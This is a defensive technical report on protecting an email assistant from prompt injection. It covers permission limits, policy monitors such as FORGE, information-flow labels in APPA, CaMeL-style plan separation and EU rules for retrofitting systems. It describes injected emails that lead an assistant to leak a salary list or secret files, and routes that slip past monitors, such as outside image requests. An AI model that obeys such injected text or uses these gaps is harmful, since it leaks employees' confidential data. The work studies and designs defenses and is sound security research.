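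Updating a model can also weaken a filter that has not changed. A probe learns to recognise patterns in one model's internal activity, and retraining the model may change those patterns. Cunningham and colleagues built their probe on the activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they could not assume it would work on a later model. A filter that uses only text depends less on the model's internals, but the updated model may still produce kinds of answer that are unfamiliar to the filter.

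The mail company has to run its own tests even if the developer has been thorough. Suppose the developer retrains the model to ignore instructions in emails. Staff may rely on the assistant to act on some of those instructions, such as a manager's request to put a meeting in the calendar. The developer may never have tested this, because it does not know how the company uses the model. The company could find the problem by testing with ordinary emails that include such requests.

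### Models that nobody can recall

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can replace the model for every customer at once. Some developers instead publish a model's parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. If somebody finds a serious weakness in such a model, the developer can publish a better version but cannot change or delete the copies people already have. All four models that He and colleagues retrained have published weights.

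Old copies of ordinary software also stay in use for years, but operators have an extra reason to delay replacing a model. A small security patch should leave most of a program's behaviour unchanged, whereas a retrained model may behave differently on any task. Careful operators will therefore test the new model before switching to it, and busy operators may put off both the testing and the switch.

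People can also undo a model's safety training. He and colleagues used public copies of open models, with the tendency to refuse already removed, as the attackers in their tests. Filters don't help here, because anyone who runs their own copy can leave them out. This matters most for jailbreaks, where the person running the model may be the one who wants to misuse it. An operator worried about prompt injection has good reason to keep the safeguards, but an attacker can still download the same model and practise on it in private for as long as they like.

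Open weights also have advantages for defenders. If the mail company ran an open-weight model on its own computers, no supplier could replace the model without warning, and the company could retrain it to resist attacks on its assistant. But the company would then be the model's developer as well as its operator, and would itself have to learn about new weaknesses, make or install repairs, and test the results.

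## Adding permissions and policy checks around an existing model

Retraining and filters make it less likely that a malicious email will fool the model. The company can also limit what the mail assistant can do if an email does fool it. This requires no change to the model, which the company only rents. David C recommends concentrating on such safeguards, which run as ordinary software outside the model. Without them, an attacker who controls the model can do anything its tools allow, however well the designers screened the incoming text.

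### Removing permissions

The smallest change is to remove permissions. If the mail assistant searched documents with the employee's own login instead of its company-wide account, the document store would block the salary list for anyone not allowed to see it. That would have prevented the theft of the three managers' salary data, but it would not help if the attacker wrote to the finance director, whose login can open the list.

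David C passes on a stricter rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't search the company's documents or send mail from an employee's account, so the assistant shouldn't be able to do either while reading a stranger's email. It could still show the employee a summary.

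To follow this rule, the company needs software that tracks who wrote each piece of text, can switch tools off, and determines when to switch them back on. The stranger's email can influence the model for as long as it stays in the conversation. Starting a new conversation solves this, but the assistant then loses track of the employee's earlier requests. Some requests can't be completed without breaking the rule. For example, to answer a customer's question about a delivery, the assistant has to read an outside email, look something up in an internal document and send a reply.

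Both measures are forms of least privilege, which is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, compare agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list its permissions once. An agent's needs depend on the request. If a user asks an agent to comment on one entry in a bug tracker, the agent needs only to open that entry and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same entry, the right permissions change. An expert can't work out these permissions beforehand because there is no program to analyse, and the user may know nothing about security. OpenAI's documentation leaves the choice to users, advising them to enable only the connectors their current task needs.

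A model can help by choosing the necessary tools based on the user's request, and the software then disables the rest. But if the employee asks the assistant to reply to a customer, the email tool has to stay on, and a thief could use it to send out stolen data.

### A reference monitor at the tool gateway

A reference monitor is a component outside the model that checks every action against a policy before the action runs. It can make finer distinctions than a permission, such as allowing email to colleagues but not to strangers, or allowing refunds only up to a certain amount. It fits naturally in the tool gateway, the program that receives the model's tool calls and carries them out. The gateway holds each call until the monitor has checked it, then either runs the call or returns a refusal with a reason.

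Some rules depend on what happened earlier. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE that records every request, message and tool result, along with which of them could have influenced which. Its policies are written in Datalog, a language of logical rules. One of their examples blocks an email if all of these are true:

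- The email is going outside the company.
- Untrusted text may have influenced it, directly or through a chain of earlier steps.
- Sensitive data may have influenced it, directly or through such a chain.

Under this rule, the mail assistant could still send a stranger the office address or send a colleague a confidential report, but it could not send the salary list to a stranger after reading a stranger's email. The monitor doesn't have to detect the malicious instruction, so rewording it doesn't help the attacker.

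In a small test, Palumbo and colleagues gave an agent a document containing an injected instruction to send top-secret files to an outside address. The agent sent the files in all five trials when it had only a written warning against leaking data. With the monitor, it sent them in none and still completed the harmless version of the task every time. The researchers also used FORGE to stop a coding agent from publishing code until security scans had covered every recent edit. In a test with 32 agents running at once, a typical check took less than a millisecond.

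FORGE guarantees that no action breaks the policy, as long as every action the policy covers passes through the monitor and the monitor's records are accurate. If the mail assistant could also load an image from an outside web server, an attacker might be able to use that request to send data out, and a monitor that checked only emails would not detect it.

There is little evidence yet on how monitors perform against an attacker who adapts to them. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, attack success against one such defence was 4.2% with fixed attacks and 2.6% with adaptive ones. Attack success against defences inside the model has risen from near zero to more than 90% when attackers adapted. The contrast is encouraging, but the paper's result is preliminary, with a sample size of only three.

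### Following data with labels

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and blocks any action that would break the label's restrictions. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, use labels with two parts. R is the set of people who may read the data, and t is how far the system trusts its source. When an agent combines data labelled (R, t) with data labelled (R′, t′), the result has the label

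(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

The symbol ∩ means that only people in both sets may read the result, and "min" means the result is only as trustworthy as its least trusted source. The agent's session also has a label, which the system updates by the same rules whenever the agent reads something.

Suppose the possible readers in the mail assistant example are the employee, the managers and a stranger, and the trust levels are "trusted" and "suspicious". The company allows the assistant to send a document only if the session is trusted and every recipient is permitted to read it.

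| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the session afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Employee asks for a summary of new mail | Everyone; trusted | Everyone; trusted |
| Assistant reads the stranger's email | Everyone; suspicious | Everyone; suspicious |
| Assistant opens the salary list | Managers; trusted | Managers; suspicious |
| Assistant tries to send the list to the stranger | None | Blocked |

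The call fails both requirements, since the stranger isn't one of the managers and the session is no longer trusted. The assistant could not show the list to the employee either, because APPA treats an answer to the user as another way for data to leave.

APPA makes this check using the label the session would have after the call. This matters for a tool that does two things at once, such as opening a legal document and emailing it to an outside lawyer. Before the call, the session has read nothing confidential, so a check of its current label would let the email go. APPA adds the document's label first and blocks the call before the tool opens anything. It checks again when the result comes back, in case the tool returned something its description did not mention.

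### Why simple labels soon block useful work

The employee has 41 new emails, and at least one is from someone the company doesn't know. Once the assistant has read it, the monitor treats the session as suspicious. In the afternoon she asks the assistant to send a delivery schedule to a regular customer, and the monitor blocks the request, although nothing is wrong with it.

Reading more data can only leave the label unchanged or make it more restrictive, because an intersection never adds a reader and a minimum never raises the trust level. With three possible readers and two trust levels, the label can tighten at most four times (3 + 2 − 1) before nobody may read anything and nothing counts as trusted. The company could start a new session, but the label would tighten again the next time a stranger's email arrived.

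Some of this caution is unnecessary, because the delivery schedule may not depend on the stranger's email. But nobody can yet reliably trace which parts of a model's input influenced a particular output. Christodorescu and colleagues write that the system therefore has to assume every input did, so the output gets the labels of all of them. They call the result label explosion. When nearly everything has nearly every restriction, the labels no longer help to tell safe actions from dangerous ones.

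### Isolated branches in APPA

APPA deals with this by letting the agent read risky material in a separate branch, which starts with a copy of the conversation and its label. When the agent reads the stranger's email there, the branch's label becomes suspicious, but the main session's label does not change. When the branch finishes, the system discards its conversation and returns only what was requested to the main session.

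Before the branch reads anything, the main session sets the format of the branch's answer. For an email about a late delivery, this might be an order number and one of three levels of urgency. The format can include dates, numbers within set limits and choices from a fixed list, but no free text, so an instruction in the email can't reach the main session. The assistant can then look up the order and send the schedule.

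A malicious email can still make the branch choose a false answer that the form accepts, such as somebody else's order number. Whoever sets up APPA has to decide whether the main session may treat the branch's answers as trusted. The system also can't undo anything the branch did with its tools before the branch ended.

Summaries are a bigger problem for the mail assistant, because a useful summary is free text. If the branch returns one, the main session takes on the email's low trust level after all. The company could install a program that cleans the text, but it would then have to trust that program.

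When APPA blocks a call, it offers the agent any permitted way to proceed that it can find. For instance, the agent may have to record a legal check before sending contract terms, remove personal details from a document, or ask for approval. An approval covers only the exact call the approver was asked about. It leaves the session's label unchanged, so an attacker cannot reuse the approval to send a different file.

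### What APPA's trial found

Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 simulated tasks with three language models. APPA's protection was on in 1,320 of them, and no attack succeeded in those. Depending on the model and the instructions, the share of tasks completed with APPA was 64.2% to 76.7% on AgentThreatBench, a published set of 24 tasks, and 87% to 91% on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios that the researchers wrote themselves.

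In half of the protected episodes, the model's instructions encouraged it to obey commands in the material it read. This is a suitable test because a monitor should work even when an attack has fooled the model. With enforcement off, the attacks succeeded in 30% to 39.5% of Bench-Corp episodes. The agents completed 90% to 92.5% of tasks in those episodes, so APPA's protection had little effect on task completion.

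Much of the task completion depended on the model having other ways to proceed after a refusal. For one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, completion on Bench-Corp fell from nearly 90% to 56.5% without branches, and to 35% without the suggested ways to proceed. No attacks succeeded in either case.

None of the 1,320 attempts succeeded, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.23% on the attack success rate. But the attempts repeat only 44 task designs, so they are far from independent. Counting each design once gives a more cautious bound of about 7%. The attacks were also fixed, so neither bound applies to an attacker who adapts to APPA's policies.

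The researchers also compared APPA with two configurations of FIDES, an earlier labelling system. The FIDES configurations completed 36% to 46% of Bench-Corp tasks, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of episodes. These results are weak evidence about FIDES in general, because the policies chosen for it omitted several of the rules that the scenarios tested. On AgentThreatBench's memory-poisoning tasks, under ordinary instructions, APPA completed 71 of 150 episodes and one FIDES configuration completed all 150. But that configuration did not check the path from memory to user, and 103 of 150 attacks succeeded when the instructions encouraged obedience.

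The paper's contact address is at Archestra, a company that may have a commercial interest in the result. Kravchenko and colleagues report no evidence from live use. Their scenarios started with correct labels and policies, whereas a real company would have to write them for files accumulated over years.

### Separating the plan from untrusted data

The most extensive change is to rebuild the agent so that the model that chooses actions never reads untrusted text. The model can stay the same, but the software around it has to use it differently. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to limit an agent, based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

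| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from preset actions and never sees their results | Almost nothing, but the agent cannot respond to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | The content of those actions, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
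| Dual LLM | One model plans and has tools; another reads outside text and has none | Whatever the reading model writes |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and reading models | The data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The action the model chose while it could see the prompt |

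CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines several of these ideas. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes three components. A planning model receives only the user's request and turns it into a Python program. A second model, which has no tools, processes outside data. The third component runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the company's policies before each tool call.

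Suppose the employee asks the mail assistant to answer a customer's question about a delivery. The planning model writes a program that reads the email, has the second model extract the order number, looks up the order, drafts a reply and sends it to the customer. If the email also tells the assistant to forward the salary list, the assistant doesn't forward it, because the program has no step for that. The email could still influence the draft. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that the second model might hide sensitive information in a reply, so CaMeL's policy checks are needed as well as its fixed plan.

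Data can also leak through the choices a program makes. Suppose a plan sends one standard reply if a contract mentions a merger and another if it does not. Neither reply quotes the contract, but the recipient learns whether it mentions a merger. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal example and concludes that labels that follow only the data are not enough for every plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that FIDES deliberately does not track secrets through such choices. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's software can also miss some of these leaks.

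A company with several agents has another problem, which is that one agent may summarise an outside document and pass the summary to a second agent as part of a request. The second agent treats everything in the request as trusted, including any instruction that survived in the summary. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this with five models, running each on 949 attacked tasks. Protecting every agent separately with CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and all the remaining successful attacks reached the second agent through a request in this way. When the agents passed outside data through a separate channel, no attack succeeded.

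The approach is hardest to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A policy can refer to an email's recipient, but a click at the same position might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner prepare for many possible screens in advance. This kept injected instructions out of the plan but reduced performance considerably, and a misleading screen could still lead the agent into the wrong branch of the plan.

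### What the measures cost in completed tasks

Palumbo and colleagues compared several measures on AgentDojo, using the same attacks and the same older model, GPT-4o. In all the configurations shown here, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. The table adds a separate test of CaMeL from *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system.

| Measure | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate | Source |
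|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 83.7% | 14.1% | Palumbo and colleagues |
| A model selects the tools for each task | 73.4% | 3.1% | Palumbo and colleagues |
| Monitor with rules for each action | 62.5% | 0.9% | Palumbo and colleagues |
| Monitor with FIDES labels | 33.2% | 0.6% | Palumbo and colleagues |
| CaMeL | 29.9% (29 of 97) | 0% (0 of 629) | *SecureClaw* |

Two policies running on the same monitor gave almost equal protection, but one allowed nearly twice as much work. The FIDES policy blocks any consequential action once the session contains untrusted text. The other policy checks whether the user requested the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. It can therefore let the assistant email a customer the employee named, even after the assistant has read a stranger's message. A company that finds its monitor too restrictive may need better rules more than a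 different product.

The CaMeL result is less certain. The rival's developers had to adapt CaMeL to run the test, and their own system completed 59 of the 97 tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected separated planning to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, since outside mail should seldom determine which actions it takes, but they assumed the planner could write a flexible enough plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures occurred because the program was already fixed when the agent turned out to need another step. The loss was generally smaller with stronger models, which write better plans. However, the tests used no policies on data, and adding those could block more work.

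Other monitors have reportedly reduced task completion by much less. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), enforcement reduced it by 8.6 percentage points. In 14 cases, 78% of those the study classified, the attacker's action was of the same type as the user's task. If an employee asks an agent to change a scheduled payment, a rule that allows changes to scheduled payments won't stop a thief from changing the account number.

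*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out what the user authorised from the request itself, then checks each call just before it runs. It reports a loss of at most three points on eight benchmarks. An adaptive attacker failed on all 30 targets outside what the user had authorised, which gives an upper bound of about 10% on the attacker's success rate by the 3/n rule. But the small benchmark loss was measured on a version that can restore a call the monitor had proposed to block, and the version covered by the strictest guarantee can't do that.

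APPA's completion rates cannot go in the same table because its developers left AgentDojo out of their evaluation. They found that recent models resisted AgentDojo's attacks even without protection, and that its tasks end after a single goal, so the test could not show whether an agent could still work afterwards.

### What an existing product must supply

Each measure depends on information or access that the product may lack.

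| Measure | Tool descriptions | Labels | Policies | Where to intercept calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing permissions | What each tool can reach | None, unless permissions depend on who wrote the text | Which tools each job needs | Existing account settings, or the gateway if permissions change during a task |
| Reference monitor | Each tool's inputs and effects | Marks on sensitive files and outside text, if the rules use them | Rules for every sensitive action | Every route by which the agent can act |
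| Information-flow control | What each tool reads and who receives its output | Permitted readers and trust level for each source | Required trust and permitted recipients for each tool | Before and after every call; branches also need control over what the model reads |
| Separate planning | Inputs and outputs exact enough to plan without seeing results | The origin of every value, if policies use it | Rules on the data that tools may receive | In new software that runs the plan |

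The mail company wrote its own gateway, so it can put a monitor there. A company that bought a finished assistant might be able to change only the assistant's account permissions, unless the supplier offered a way to intercept its calls. Even with access to the code, it can be difficult to find every route by which an agent can act. An agent may write directly to a network connection, bypassing the gateway, and FORGE's guarantees don't cover such actions.

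Existing products often seem to have few checks near their sensitive operations. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) used automated analysis of the source code of 67 agent projects and found 23,866 places where the code might run a command, change a file or do something similar. It found signs of a safeguard at 12.88% of them. The rest aren't necessarily vulnerable, because an agent may never reach some of those operations and the analysis may have missed safeguards elsewhere in the system. Some of the safeguards it did find may also be ineffective. The study is a better guide to how many places a developer would have to check than to how many are vulnerable.

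The project can start before every tool has a label. In APPA, a tool without a label adds an "unknown" to the session, and work continues until an action depends on the missing information. The system then uses an approved procedure to find the label, or blocks the action if there is none. The mail company could begin with outgoing email and add its other tools over time. A wrong label is worse than a missing one because the monitor will act on it. If the finance folder that someone opened to all staff in 2019 gets its label from its current permissions, the monitor will treat everyone in the company as a permitted reader.

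### Policies are hard to write, and approvals tire people

A monitor enforces whatever policy it is given, even a bad one. Christodorescu and colleagues consider writing policies for agents an unsolved problem. A policy that is too strict will annoy staff until someone switches it off, and one that is too loose will let attacks through while people believe the monitor is stopping them.

Many organisations arguably already have suitable rules in ordinary language. Palumbo and colleagues use a language model to translate such rules into Datalog, then check that every requirement has a rule and every rule has a requirement behind it. Software can also look for rules that contradict each other. The researchers tested this on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, each with hundreds of lines of written policy. With a monitor enforcing the rules, average task success across three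 models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop, though one model did slightly worse. When the monitor refused an action, it gave a reason, so the agent could correct its mistake.

This is good evidence that enforcement need not interfere with work when the rules are clear. But refund rules are unusually clear. Few companies have written down what employees may learn from each other's email. A model could instead write a new policy for each request, as a system called Conseca does. That saves work, but Palumbo and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the policy will match what the user meant.

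Asking a person to approve each sensitive action avoids some of these difficulties, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. They consider the burden fairly low for an email assistant on a desktop computer, since the user has just asked for the action and expects to see it. Checking a long message through a voice assistant would be much harder. Even an attentive reviewer could miss data hidden in invisible characters.

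A monitor can reduce the number of approvals by requiring them only when a rule would otherwise block the call. If the mail assistant needed approval only for messages that might carry internal data to outsiders, the employee would see few requests and have more reason to read them. APPA can also send a request to a fixed rule or a second model instead of a person. A second model can make mistakes, so APPA limits in advance what each approver may allow.

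Interruptions make an agent less useful even when nobody approves anything dangerous. *AgentDyn* (2026), which retested ten defences on tasks that change as the agent works, reports that agents often stopped to ask for confirmation and completed far fewer tasks as a result. Kravchenko and colleagues leave approval fatigue to future research, so APPA's trial does not show how often a busy employee would approve an attack.

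## Whether secure design can be retrofitted

The company can narrow the mail assistant's permissions, put a monitor at its gateway and start keeping logs, all without touching the model it rents. To retrofit a system is to give it, once it is in use, a security property that its builders left out. Sceptics would say that the company is only making an insecure assistant less dangerous, and that later work cannot make it secure by design. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

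1. Secure design depends on decisions that people make early, before there is a system to protect.
2. Language models do not separate instructions from data.
3. Measures added later only overlay that separation on a technology that lacks it.
4. Therefore, a system built without secure design cannot acquire it.

The first premise is common in secure-by-design guidance, and explains why ETSI wants a risk assessment while an organisation is still deciding whether to build. The second and third come from David C's December 2025 essay for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. David C argues that a language model contains neither instructions nor data, "only ever 'next token'". Researchers are trying to detect injection attempts, to train models to prioritise real instructions, and to mark for the model which text is data. David C regards all three as attempts to impose a distinction between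 instructions and data on a technology that does not make one.

In an essay, David C warns of a wave of breaches if developers keep adding AI to applications without designing for prompt injection, but does not discuss whether developers could repair those applications afterwards.

### How developers fixed SQL injection

The essay's main comparison, with SQL injection, is also a good test of the first premise because many websites were already running when their owners had to deal with the flaw.

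Suppose an old online staff directory pastes whatever surname a visitor types straight into a database command. If the program used a parameterised query instead, it would send the command with a placeholder for the surname, and the database would not treat anything typed there as an instruction.

A developer can make this change to a directory that has been running for years by finding each place where the program builds a command from a visitor's text and rewriting that code. The stored data doesn't change, and visitors notice nothing. A site whose builders never thought about SQL injection can therefore gain the same protection against it as a new one. The first premise is too strong if it means that security left out of the original design can never be added.

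The history of SQL injection is less encouraging. According to David C, researchers first described the flaw in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL databases were already a core part of many websites and few of those sites had dealt with the risk. Better defaults and methods came only after a decade of break-ins and leaks, even though programmers could remove the flaw completely. It is now rare in websites.

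The account is also brief, gives no figures, and doesn't distinguish repaired old sites from replaced ones. Better defaults mostly protect new code, so much of the decline in SQL injection may have come from replacing old sites. The decline shows that a whole industry can get rid of a flaw, but it is weaker evidence that the owners of old systems will go back and fix them.

### Where the comparison fails

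Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, so a developer cannot remove prompt injection from an assistant by rewriting the code that handles outside text. Adversarial training makes the attack less likely to work but does not rule it out.

The second difference is that an agent often needs to take direction from what it reads, whereas a staff directory never needs to treat a surname as an instruction. This difference would remain even if somebody found a way to separate instructions from data. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to summarise an entry in a bug tracker, finds that the entry depends on another one, and decides to summarise both. An agent also has to act on a tool's documentation to learn to use the tool. A perfect barrier would stop this useful behaviour along with the attacks. Christodorescu and colleagues think that whether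 a change of task is legitimate depends on where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

They suggest a closer parallel in software that loads other people's code while it runs, as web browsers do. A single page may load scripts from several outside companies, and the browser cannot determine from a script's code whether it is malicious. Instead, it enforces rules about which outside scripts a page may load and what data each may read. It can also check that a script has not changed since the site's developer approved it.

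Browsers are a more hopeful comparison for retrofitting, because they can contain a script without understanding it. But a browser can normally identify the address a script came from, while the origin of an instruction is hard to establish once it is part of a model's input. Browsers can also confine a script to a sandbox, a restricted space from which it can reach very little. For agents, Christodorescu and colleagues found that sandboxing was either unavailable or dependent on the model's own training. Systems such as APPA are attempts to provide both sandboxing and a way to identify where instructions came from, from outside the model.

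### New systems use the same models

Suppose a second company starts building a mail assistant tomorrow and involves security engineers from the first day. It will rent the same kind of model, and a stranger's email will be able to mislead that model too. The second and third premises therefore apply equally to both assistants. If those premises meant that the old assistant could never be secure by design, the same would be true of the new one, and designing for security early would be pointless.

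Any advantage the second company has must come from the architecture, permissions and records around the model. Much of that can change after release. For example, an engineer can make the old assistant's document search use each employee's own login, as an engineer on the new project could have done from the start.

The third premise is also narrower than it seems. All three approaches that David C describes as overlays try to make the model, or a detector beside it, interpret text correctly. The same essay also recommends a different kind of measure, ordinary software that limits what the system can do. If the document store blocks access to the salary list, the model can't open it even if it takes the stranger's email for an instruction.

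Security engineers call the parts of a system that everything else relies on the trusted computing base, and they try to keep it small and predictable. In many agents the model is a central part of that base. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that this is a poor foundation, because an attacker can look for the 1% of cases in which a 99% reliable access check fails, and nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. They think building provable defences on such a base may be impossible. The alternative is to make security depend on software that behaves the same way every time. A company that didn't design its assistant this way in the first year can still make the change in the third.

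Their case studies support this. In a demonstrated theft of data from Microsoft Copilot, they found violations of three principles: least privilege, control of information flow, and complete mediation, which means checking every action. All three apply to the system around the model, so engineers can enforce them better without retraining the model.

Sometimes an existing design has a convenient place for a new check. Rules about a browser agent's clicks are hard to write, so ceLLMate, a system that Christodorescu and colleagues discuss, instead checks the messages that the browser sends to websites. The agent can go on clicking as before. But ceLLMate relies on information from the websites' developers, so the agent's owner can't complete the retrofit alone.

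The sceptics' conclusion therefore does not follow, at least as they state it. Neither company can trust its model to ignore a stranger's instructions, so both have to limit the damage by other means. The older company has more work to do, some of which it can no longer do.

### What later work cannot recover

A developer that did not record where its public training data came from cannot check whether a newly reported poisoning attack affected its model. It could train another model on documented data, but that would cost as much as replacing the model, because it would be a replacement. A company that rents its model can more easily move to a better-documented one and repeat its tests, but it cannot recover logs it never kept. If the mail assistant starts recording its tool calls today, those records still won't show which documents it opened last year.

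Employees may come to rely on permissions that an AI assistant should never have had. Suppose the sales team asks the assistant for prices from a finance folder that the team cannot open, and someone in purchasing has written a script that gets the assistant to email a report to suppliers every Monday. Both uses will fail when the company removes those permissions. Because there are no logs, the company has no list of such uses and will learn about them from complaints.

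It would be better to record the assistant's activity for a month, find out who relies on what, and give those people the access they need before reducing the assistant's. The assistant is still open to attack during that month, so the company should first block its emails to outside addresses, even though purchasing will complain. The second company avoids all this because its staff never came to rely on access that later had to be removed. This may be the largest practical advantage of designing early, and it grows with every month that an insecure system stays in use.

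**Components that someone else controls.** Neither company can inspect or retrain a rented model, so the new assistant starts with much the same problem as the existing one. ETSI recommends that operators get assurance that outside parties can deal with the risks they are responsible for, and that contracts with cloud services support the standard's security requirements. A company that has not yet chosen a supplier has more bargaining power when it asks for terms such as numbered model versions and notice of changes. One that has spent two years fitting its prompts, filters and tests to a particular model can still ask, but the supplier knows that leaving would be expensive.

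### An audit of the mail assistant

The European standard EN 304 223 allows a more precise estimate of how much the company can recover. The audit below is the author's own analysis, and no assessor has confirmed it. It covers the 49 provisions that contain a requirement and leaves out the recommendations. It assumes that the company did no security testing before release and is now willing to do the work.

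A provision counts as needing redesign if the company would have to reconsider the decision about what the assistant can access or do. The last column of numbers covers provisions that are mainly the responsibility of the model's developer, or that the company can meet only with the developer's help.

| Principle | Can meet now | Only by redesign | Can no longer meet | Depends on the model's developer | Main task or obstacle |
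|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Awareness | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Train staff and programmers about attacks on AI |
| 2. Design for security | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Narrow the permissions; the decision to build is past |
| 3. Threats and risks | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Write the missing threat model |
| 4. Human responsibility | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Build an approval step that works |
| 5. Assets | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Stop staff from reaching files they may not open |
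| 6. Infrastructure | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Write an incident plan and a policy for vulnerability reports |
| 7. Supply chain | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Assess the rented model |
| 8. Documentation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Training-data records are the developer's |
| 9. Testing | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | The first release went out untested |
| 10. Communication | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tell staff what the assistant reads and how it can fail |
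| 11. Updates | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Plan for weaknesses that no update can fix |
| 12. Monitoring | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Start logging |
| 13. End of life | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Be ready to delete data and settings securely |
| **Total** | **34** | **5** | **3** | **7** | |

The company can meet 34 of the 49 requirements now, but this is limited evidence that secure design can be retrofitted, because most of the 34 call for documents, training and plans. A few weeks of diligent work would satisfy nearly all of them, and an attacker could still obtain the salary list with a well-written email. The company would comply with the provisions on audit trails and logs only from the day it started keeping them, and earlier records would be permanently missing.

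The five that need redesign matter far more for security. They require the company to:

- limit the assistant's permissions to what its function needs (5.1.2-6)
- design it to withstand attacks (5.1.2-2), at least on the milder reading that allows some remaining risk
- protect sensitive data from unauthorised access (5.2.1-4)
- build technical measures to support human oversight, if it relies on people to approve actions (5.1.4-3)
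- involve the data custodian in deciding what data the assistant needs (5.1.2-1.1).

The last is more than a formality because the custodian is the person most likely to object to a company-wide search account. That objection would have been useful before release, and a redesign gives the custodian another chance to raise it.

The company can no longer meet three requirements because the time to do so has passed. It can't assess the risks as part of deciding whether to create the assistant (5.1.2-1), and it can't test the first version before releasing and deploying it (5.2.5-1 and 5.2.5-2). It can still assess whether to keep the assistant, and it can test every later version. If the assistant is now well tested and has narrow permissions, the missed steps don't make it easier to attack, but they do matter if the company claims to conform. A strict assessor might reject the claim, while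 a more lenient one might treat a thoroughly redesigned assistant as a new system and judge only the new process.

Other readers could sort some provisions differently. Provision 5.2.5-1 calls for released systems to "have been tested", and a company might argue that a test today satisfies those words. The duty to tell staff before a model update is among the seven that depend on the model's developer, because the company can perform it only if the developer gives it notice first.

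### When the remaining risk is too high

Some systems should be withdrawn after an audit. David C concludes that a task may not be a good use of a language model if the system's security cannot tolerate the risk that remains after every reasonable measure. To estimate how bad an injection could be, David C proposes imagining the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the system's tools.

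As released, the mail assistant fails this test, because no company would let a stranger search all its documents and send mail from its employees' accounts. After a redesign, the stranger might still distort a summary or insert a false order number into a draft that an employee then reads. Many companies would accept that risk to save time on email. Few should accept it from an assistant that pays invoices without review, because changing one account number would be enough to steal a payment.

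*Computer Weekly*'s *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* claims that most objective authorities agree the only way to avoid these attacks is to stop using language models altogether, which the article considers no longer really possible. That may be right about avoiding every attack, but it oversimplifies the choice. A company can judge each use separately, and could keep the summaries while giving up automatic replies.

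The decision is harder for a system already in use, because withdrawing a feature is more disruptive than cancelling a plan when people rely on that feature for their work. Managers under that pressure may judge a risk acceptable because they have already been living with it. The company could guard against this by writing down, before the redesign begins, which test results would make it switch a feature off.

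### What the law asks of products already on the market

EU law mostly exempts old products from new rules until somebody changes them, but there are important exceptions. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act treat changes differently from each other.

Article 111 of the AI Act contains the rules for existing systems, including the grace period for high-risk systems whose design does not change significantly. The European Union rewrote part of the article in 2026. According to the amendment's preamble, a provider that lawfully sold or put into service even one unit of a system before the deadline may keep supplying units of the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same.

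Systems intended for public authorities get no such permanent exemption, and their providers and deployers have to comply by August 2030 whether or not the design changes. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI also apply to old systems. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* includes further deadlines for older general-purpose models and for the EU's own large IT systems.

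The Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for software and connected hardware. Products on the market before 11 December 2027 must meet the full requirements only if they are substantially modified. The duty to report attacks covers these older products even if they are not modified.

| Product already on the market | What it must meet | When |
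|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI system in a listed field | High-risk requirements of the AI Act | After a significant design change from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI system in a regulated product | The same | After a significant design change from 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI system intended for public authorities | The same | By 2 August 2030, even if unchanged |
| Part of an EU large-scale IT system, in use before 2 August 2027 | The AI Act | By 31 December 2030 |
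| General-purpose AI model from before 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for such models | By 2 August 2027 |
| AI system generating text, images, audio or video, from before 2 August 2026 | Marking of its output | By 2 December 2026 |
| Software or hardware under the Cyber Resilience Act, from before 11 December 2027 | Security requirements of that Act | After a substantial modification from that date |
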